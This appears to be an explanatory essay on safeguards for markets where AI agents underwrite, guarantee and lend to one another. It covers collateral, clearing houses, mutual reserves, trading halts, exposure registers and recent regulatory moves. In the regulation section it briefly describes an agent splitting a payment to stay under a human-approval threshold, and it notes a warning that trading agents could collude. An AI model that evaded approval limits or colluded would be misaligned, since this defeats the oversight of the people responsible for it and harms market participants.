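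If the fraction an agent must pledge depends on risk, it rises when conditions worsen. In one of the settings in *Quantifying Trust*, an agent handling $1,000 pledges $142 when the underwriter puts its chance of failure at 2 percent, and $378 at 15 percent. If a faulty update led an underwriter to raise its estimate from 2 to 15 percent for a hundred such agents on the same afternoon, together they would need another $23,600. If they all sold the same token to raise it, the token's price would fall and other agents would have to pledge more too.

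Creditors can soften this by asking for more in calm periods. European rules let clearing houses, which guarantee trades between their members, add a 25 percent buffer that members can use up when requirements rise. On a requirement of $142 the buffer is $35.50, a small part of the extra $236 needed in bad months. A constant requirement of $260 would avoid the call, but the hundred agents would tie up an extra $11,800 in calm months, and their creditors would hold $11,800 less than the formula recommends in bad months.

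A protocol could require collateral with a steady price, such as a stablecoin, but then every agent would depend on the same issuer. In March 2023 the stablecoin USDC fell below 90 cents after its issuer disclosed that $3.3 billion of its reserves was at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. USDC recovered within days, after the US government promised to protect all the bank's depositors.

Capital rules can raise premiums. An underwriter without enough capital to serve the whole market gains less by undercutting its rivals, and a stricter rule also keeps out newcomers that might have undercut the existing underwriters.

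### Exposure limits

International bank rules generally cap a bank's exposure to one counterparty at 25 percent of its core capital. Under that cap, an agent with a net worth of $10 could have no more than $2.50 at risk with any other agent, so at least four would have to fail to wipe out its net worth. The cap has to apply to owners, or one owner could borrow up to the limit under each of ten names.

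Smaller exposures give lenders less reason to check borrowers. Suppose one borrower in ten is a bad risk with a 20 percent chance of defaulting, and a $1 check would reveal this. The check saves an average of $20 on a $1,000 loan but only 5 cents on a $2.50 loan, so 400 small lenders might each skip a check that one large lender would make.

Spreading risk also makes underwriters more alike. Suppose two underwriters, each with $600 of capital, cover two groups of traders whose losses are independent. In a given month, each group has an 8 percent chance of losing $700 and a 2 percent chance of losing $1,400. The underwriters can cover one group each, or split the losses of both groups equally.

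| | One group each | Half of both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given underwriter fails | 10% | 4.6% |
| Chance that both fail | 1% | 4.6% |
| Average unpaid claims per month | $48 | $12 |

The economist Wolf Wagner argued more generally in 2010 that diversification lowers each bank's chance of failing but can raise the chance that banks fail together. In the example, customers still do much better on average when the underwriters share both groups. Sharing is worse only if losing both underwriters at once does enough extra damage, for instance because nobody is left to take over their policies. A supervisor that looked at each underwriter separately would see the improvement but miss the risk of both failing at once.

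### Central clearing

A clearing house replaces each contract between two members with a pair of contracts, so that each member deals only with the clearing house. It can then cancel offsetting debts. In the ring where four agents each owed the next $100, these debts cancel out, leaving only the $10 that each agent owes its users. A clearing house would also reveal that the two insurers advertising $200 of backing had only $80 of capital, because their policies on each other would cancel.

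Clearing changes who bears the original loss. When agent 1 in the ring lost its $20 without clearing, its users lost 91 cents and agent 2 lost $9.09. With clearing, agent 2 loses nothing and agent 1's users lose the full $10. But if default destroys half of a failing agent's assets, clearing prevents the cascade, and users of the four agents recover $30 of their $40 instead of $5.

Most contracts do not cancel so neatly, and guarantees may not fall due for months. The clearing house therefore takes collateral, called margin, from every member and collects contributions to a default fund. If a member fails, money typically comes from these sources in order:

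1. the failed member's margin
2. the failed member's contribution to the default fund
3. some of the clearing house's own capital
4. the other members' contributions to the default fund
5. further payments that the rules allow the clearing house to demand from surviving members

Suppose ten underwriters each post $500 of margin and $100 for the default fund, and the clearing house adds $50. Each member that fails leaves a loss of $900.

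| Members that fail together | Total loss | Paid from failed members' money | Paid by the clearing house | Paid by survivors' fund | Still unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $900 | $600 | $50 | $250 | $0 |
| 2 | $1,800 | $1,200 | $50 | $550 | $0 |
| 3 | $2,700 | $1,800 | $50 | $700 | $150 |

International standards expect the most important clearing houses to withstand the failure of their two largest members. Two may be too few for underwriters that run on the same foundation model.

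A single member's default caused serious trouble at Nasdaq Clearing in Stockholm in September 2018. The gap between Nordic and German electricity prices moved sharply against Einar Aas, a Norwegian trader who was a member in his own right, and he could not meet a margin call. The clearing house declared him in default and auctioned his positions. The loss exceeded the money he had posted by €114 million. Nasdaq covered the first €7 million, and the members' default fund covered the other €107 million. This used up about two thirds of the fund, which members had to top up within days. In 2021 the Swedish regulator fined Nasdaq Clearing 300 million kronor for shortcomings in its risk management.

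The safeguard worked in that the clearing house survived and Aas's trading partners were paid, but it passed his loss to firms that had never chosen to deal with him. When the clearing house guarantees every trade, members also have less reason to examine one another, and they all depend on its margin model being right. A government would find it very hard to let an important clearing house fail, which encourages everyone to rely on rescue.

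Putting only some contracts through a clearing house can increase exposures, as Darrell Duffie and Haoxiang Zhu showed in 2011. Suppose agent A owes agent B $100 on a guarantee, and B owes A $80 on a loan. They can offset the debts, leaving B with $20 at risk. If a clearing house takes over the guarantee but not the loan, it has $100 at risk with A, and A has $80 at risk with B.

A clearing house could also help a cartel. If its members decide who may join, they can exclude an underwriter that charges too little, much as they could refuse to reinsure it.

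### When clearing means checking the work

Some proposals for AI agents use "clearing" to mean something else. In *RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026), it means deciding whether an agent did what it promised. An agent with permission to book a flight can pay an honest airline and still book the wrong week. Escrow and insurance cannot deal with such a mistake until somebody decides whether the agent failed and who was responsible.

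The protocol starts with a signed description of the job, including the kinds of evidence that will count. Software collects that evidence as the agent works. Several verifiers, which can include programs, language models and people, then examine it and state the basis for their verdicts. The protocol combines the verdicts and issues instructions to release a fee, pay a claim or take collateral. These instructions are provisional until any appeal period ends.

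The protocol's main guarantee is that no significant payment may rest on evidence weaker than the contract requires. This sets a minimum quality of evidence, but the verdict can still be wrong, since a genuine receipt can describe the wrong purchase. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan work for Evolutionairy AI, the company behind the protocol, and present a specification rather than results from a working market.

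RAILS could help against false claims, but it does not guarantee anyone's debts. A customer who wins a correct verdict against a bankrupt insurer still gets nothing. A long appeal period can also leave an honest creditor short of cash. If thousands of underwriters use the same verifiers, one flaw could produce thousands of wrong payments.

### Mutual reserves

Members of a mutual reserve share losses that would ruin any one of them. Shipowners have done this since 1855 through what became protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which they formed after a change in British law exposed them to liabilities that insurers did not want to cover. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) uses the clubs as its model for AI risk pools. Twelve clubs now cover more than 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share claims above $10 million, buy reinsurance for claims of up to $3.1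 billion, and have agreed to share larger losses, up to about $9 billion.

Afroze proposes separate pools for finance, health care and human resources. The members would be companies that sell or use AI, not the agents themselves. Companies above a certain size, such as a vendor whose systems process more than 100,000 credit applications a year, would have to join, so that safe companies could not opt out and leave the risky ones in the pool. A pool would compensate victims without making them prove fault, then try to recover the money from negligent members.

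Each of the three pools might bear the first $50 million of a claim, split the part between $50 million and $500 million equally with the other two, and buy reinsurance for the rest. If one pool faces a $400 million claim, it pays about $167 million and the others pay about $117 million each. But if a flaw in a widely used model causes a $400 million claim in each of the three sectors, each pool pays $400 million, the same as it would without sharing.

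Afroze argues that sharing losses encourages members to take care, but in a large pool it may do the opposite. If a hundred members share losses equally, one that causes a $1 million loss bears only $10,000 of it. The shipping clubs counter this by inspecting ships, charging riskier members more and refusing cover. A pool of agents would need similar powers, as well as a way to collect emergency contributions from members that can disappear.

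Afroze also wants pools to have qualified immunity from competition law, since rivals would be agreeing on contributions and safety standards. She says the shipping clubs have long had such protection. It has been less secure in Europe. The clubs' agreements limit how far one club can undercut another to win a member, and the European Commission examined them in the 1980s and 1990s and again from 2010 to 2012. It closed the last investigation without finding an infringement. Immunity for a pool of underwriting agents could protect price fixing as well as useful risk sharing.

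### Whether agents would pay their share

A mutual reserve is exposed to free riders, members that hope the others will fill it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a game with a similar problem. Six players started with 40 units each and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, there was a stated probability that a catastrophe would destroy everyone's remaining money.

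Each player starts with 40, and an equal share of the target is 20, so players who pay their share keep 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 unless the catastrophe happens. For players that care only about average payoffs, paying equal shares is therefore better for the group only if the risk of catastrophe is above 50 percent.

Huynh and colleagues tested five models from different companies in 3,950 games. Four contributed about the fair share at every risk above zero. At a risk of 10 percent, players that do this finish with 20 units, but they would average 36 if they contributed nothing. Four of the five models also contributed when there was no risk. Several could correctly identify which strategy earned more at a given risk, but this hardly changed what they did.

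When told that only their own payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from small contributions at low risk to the fair share at high risk.

This result is mildly encouraging for a mutual reserve, because the models did not generally leave the others to pay. But if members pay a habitual amount, the reserve will not grow with the danger unless somebody raises the target. The basic prompt also named the target and included two hints at an equal split, whereas members of a real reserve may not know how much it needs. The pool in the game prevents a disaster, while a mutual reserve covers losses after one.

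Cooperation was also fragile. If all six players aim for exactly 120 and one contributes nothing in the last round, the pool ends at 118 and misses the target. Whoever contributes less than the others in a group also earns more, whether or not the group succeeds. When Huynh and colleagues simulated players copying higher earners, the model that contributed least prevailed in a population of six. In a population of 30 that formed groups at random, a model that contributed exactly its fair share prevailed at moderate and high risk. Voluntary contributions may therefore be unreliable in small, fixed groups of underwriters.

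### Losses too large for any pool

For catastrophes, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, Trout and colleagues suggest a separate mutual for developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems. They also suggest catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government backstops. Investors in a catastrophe bond earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs.

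A mutual with five equal members would charge each of them $2 billion for a $10 billion loss. Each would have a much stronger reason to watch the others' safety work than a member of a hundred-company pool would. But five members offer little diversification, and a weakness in a technique they all use could ruin the mutual. The members would also be close competitors with a regular reason to meet and exchange information.

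Trout and colleagues argue for planning government support in advance because insurers withdrawing coverage can do more harm than the disaster itself. In their worst case, an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage costs several trillion dollars of economic output. They compare this with the aftermath of the 11 September 2001 attacks, when insurers stopped covering terrorism and some construction projects stalled.

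In 2002 the US government created a programme that shares terrorism losses with insurers. It now pays 80 percent of an insurer's losses above a deductible, but only if the industry's total losses exceed $200 million. A similar threshold for AI agents would cover those that fail together but not one that fails alone, which would give owners a reason to choose the same model as everyone else. The government could offset this by charging more to back agents that run on widely used models, if it knew which agents those were.

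### Trading halts

A halt interrupts forced sales and gives people time to find cash or check a rumour. In the earlier example, a protocol sold agent A's tokens, which pushed agent B past its limit. A pause at that point would have given B time to repay $1.30 and avoid a forced sale of its own tokens. US stock exchanges similarly pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent, which happened four times in March 2020.

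Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that the Bank was considering a broader safeguard and examining whether markets need "circuit breakers or kill switches" in case faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She also doubted that a human could realistically approve everything agents do, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The Bank was working with the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and Germany's central bank on simulations to study what makes agents copy one another.

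Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading after a share index fell 5 percent and closed the market after it fell 7 percent. On 7 January the index reached the 5 percent limit soon after opening. When trading resumed, the index reached the 7 percent limit within minutes, and the exchanges closed for the day. The authorities suspended the rule that evening, three days after its first use. Prices might have fallen anyway, but the two limits were so close together that sellers had good reason to hurry. Agents that could calculate the distance to a limit might hurry more, though nobody has shown this.

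Halting forced sales can also move losses from borrowers to lenders. If a protocol stops forced sales when A's tokens reach 87.5 cents and they then fall to 60 cents on other exchanges, the lender can recover less than $60 of the $70 it lent. Its guarantor has to pay the rest. Halting one protocol may send sellers to another, and no single authority can stop every market on which a token trades.

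Switching off a faulty model is riskier when agents owe one another money. Every agent running on it stops at once, including those that were about to repay a loan or process a claim. Contracts could postpone such payments automatically, but the creditors would then need cash from elsewhere.

### Limits on reliance on one model

An underwriter could cap the share of its policies that depend on any one model. In the pool of 1,000 policies, a rare fault produces 1,000 claims about once in 340 years. If the policies were divided equally among four models, each with an independent fault of the same rarity, a fault would strike about once in 85 years and cause 250 claims. A reserve for 21 claims is far too small in either case. The cap helps an underwriter that can pay about 260 claims but not 1,000, so it works best with a capital rule.

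Insurers call the build-up of exposure to one cause accumulation. To model it, an insurer imagines a particular event, such as a day-long failure of a popular AI model, and adds up the resulting claims across all its policies. Trout and colleagues recommend that reinsurers track this exposure and that Lloyd's and the UK's insurance regulator commission disaster scenarios. They also want an industry research body like those that insurers fund for road and building safety. But if every insurer used the same accumulation model, an error in it would leave them all short of money for claims at the same time.

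Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by the failure of an upstream model provider. The exclusion protects insurers from insolvency but leaves their customers uncovered for the event most likely to hurt all those customers at once.

Diversity may be hard to achieve. The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 196 firms in 2026. Three companies accounted for 54 percent of the reported relationships with model providers, and three for 79 percent of those with cloud and computing providers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). Firms often described their cloud providers as both critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them.

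A cap can force firms to use weaker models, and firms that share a backup model may still fail together when they all switch to it. The cap may not lower premiums either, since mixing models did not reliably reduce prices in Lee's experiment.

### Public registers of exposures

A register of who covers whom could reveal circular insurance and stop an underwriter from pledging the same reserve too many times. After the 2008 crisis, the G20 governments agreed that dealers should report their private swaps to central databases. Nothing as complete exists for firms' dependence on AI. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, found that authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI, with missing data and inconsistent definitions, according to PYMNTS's *FSB and BIS Warn Financial Authorities About Potential Risks of AI*.

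Publishing prices can help sellers coordinate. In 1993 the Danish competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. Within a year, average prices rose by 15 to 20 percent. The economists Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard concluded that the data had probably made it easier for firms to avoid undercutting one another.

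Delaying the data would make it less useful to a cartel. In the earlier example, where each underwriter has a 10 percent chance of disappearing every month, up to nine can keep the premium high if rivals respond to a price cut after one month. If rivals learn of the cut only after six months, the number falls to two. In practice, rivals might notice sooner because they would be losing customers.

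An insurer can sell a hundred policies in minutes, so buyers need to know immediately how much it has promised. A register could publish each insurer's reserves and total cover immediately and disclose premiums only to a supervisor. But if one insurer's total cover rose suddenly, the others could still infer that it had probably cut its price. Publishing only market-wide totals would prevent this, but buyers would no longer be able to see which insurer was in trouble.

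A register that reveals trouble may start a run. If members of the ten-agent guarantee pool saw four others leaving, they would have good reason to follow, even if the pool's loans were sound. Keeping the register secret would not make the pool safer, because losses could then build up unnoticed. Stopping members from withdrawing money that still backs guarantees would help more.

### Partial separation from the human economy

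Designers of agent markets could try to stop a failure from causing damage outside them. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of linked agent markets a "sandbox economy" and classifies such economies by whether somebody planned them and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily events inside and outside the economy affect each other. The researchers think the current path leads to a large, unplanned and highly permeable agent economy.

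One proposed remedy is a separate currency for agents, with rules and perhaps human oversight for exchanging it into ordinary money. Rapid trading among agents would then have less direct effect on human markets. The proposal does not seal the agents off completely, because an economy that nobody outside could use would be worthless. No single company or government controls how open the boundary is, so separation needs many parties to agree.

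Agents could start a run on the exchange where they trade tokens for dollars. Suppose they hold a million tokens that they can exchange for $1 each, but the exchange has only $400,000. A limit of $50,000 a day would make the money last eight days instead of minutes, and the owners might use the time to bring in more. But every agent would still want to be near the front of the queue. Paying 40 cents for every token would remove that incentive but impose the loss immediately. Holding the full $1 million would prevent a run but leave all that money idle.

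A separate currency also cannot protect people who depend on agents' work. If an agent that pays a company's suppliers stops, the suppliers go unpaid even if they own no tokens. Separation might still reduce reliance on government rescue, because a government has less reason to save agents whose failure cannot spread far. This is conjecture, since Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework but do not test such a boundary.

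### What regulators have done

On 10 June 2026, the FSB published non-binding draft practices for financial firms' use of AI. They include limits on what agents may do and human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set value, according to CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not intend the draft to set an international standard or to address the risks of frontier models.

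The final version, published on 15 October, goes further on agents, calling for closer human oversight in higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based rules for when an agent must ask permission. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI as "synthetic employees", and warned instead that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

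Requiring human approval also has side effects. An agent that needs permission for payments above $1,000 can avoid asking by splitting a $5,000 payment into six smaller ones, unless the rule counts them together. And if hundreds of agents need approval to meet margin calls on the same afternoon, some will default while they wait.

In January 2026, a UK parliamentary committee accused the Bank of England and the FCA of taking a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The Bank rejected this in April and described its simulations and scenario analysis, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In October the FCA said that its rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses. It also promised to work with industry and AI developers on a framework for the identity, authority and accountability of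 agents that act for customers, as The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) explains. Near-miss reports could help insurers estimate risks for which they have few past claims.

The Bank and the FCA published their survey later that month. Of the 105 firms that answered it in full, 80 percent had deployed agents, but only 2 percent had given any of them broad autonomy. In November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee judged that agents still had a limited role in the most important financial functions. It called for safeguards to grow with the agents' authority, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee also said questions of liability and compensation remained open. One member, Jonathan Hall, warned the same month that trading agents could collude as well as amplify volatility, as Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England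 warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that later in November the Bank said recent failures of Microsoft's and Google's cloud services showed why financial firms should avoid depending on one provider of critical software. None of these measures was designed for a market in which agents guarantee one another's debts.

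### What falls outside financial regulation

The FSB's practices are for financial institutions. A software company whose agents guarantee one another, or an anonymous person running a lending pool, may not count as one. The gaps in coverage differ from country to country. The European Union's main law on crypto-assets, for example, does not cover crypto-asset lending or fully decentralised services.

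Some agent underwriters may be illegal rather than unregulated. Selling insurance in the UK requires authorisation, and so can selling guarantees for a premium. An owner whose agent charges $25 to guarantee a trader might be breaking the law without knowing it. But a regulator first has to find the owner, who may live in another country, and a smart contract can keep selling cover in the meantime.

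Regulators have more influence where agents' money passes through ordinary finance. They can set rules for banks, exchanges and the companies that issue stablecoins, and some issuers can freeze tokens at a particular address. Freezing a dishonest guarantor's reserve could stop the guarantor's owner from taking the money, but it would also stop the guarantor from paying valid claims. A regulator would therefore need a way to release the money to the guarantor's creditors before they defaulted too.
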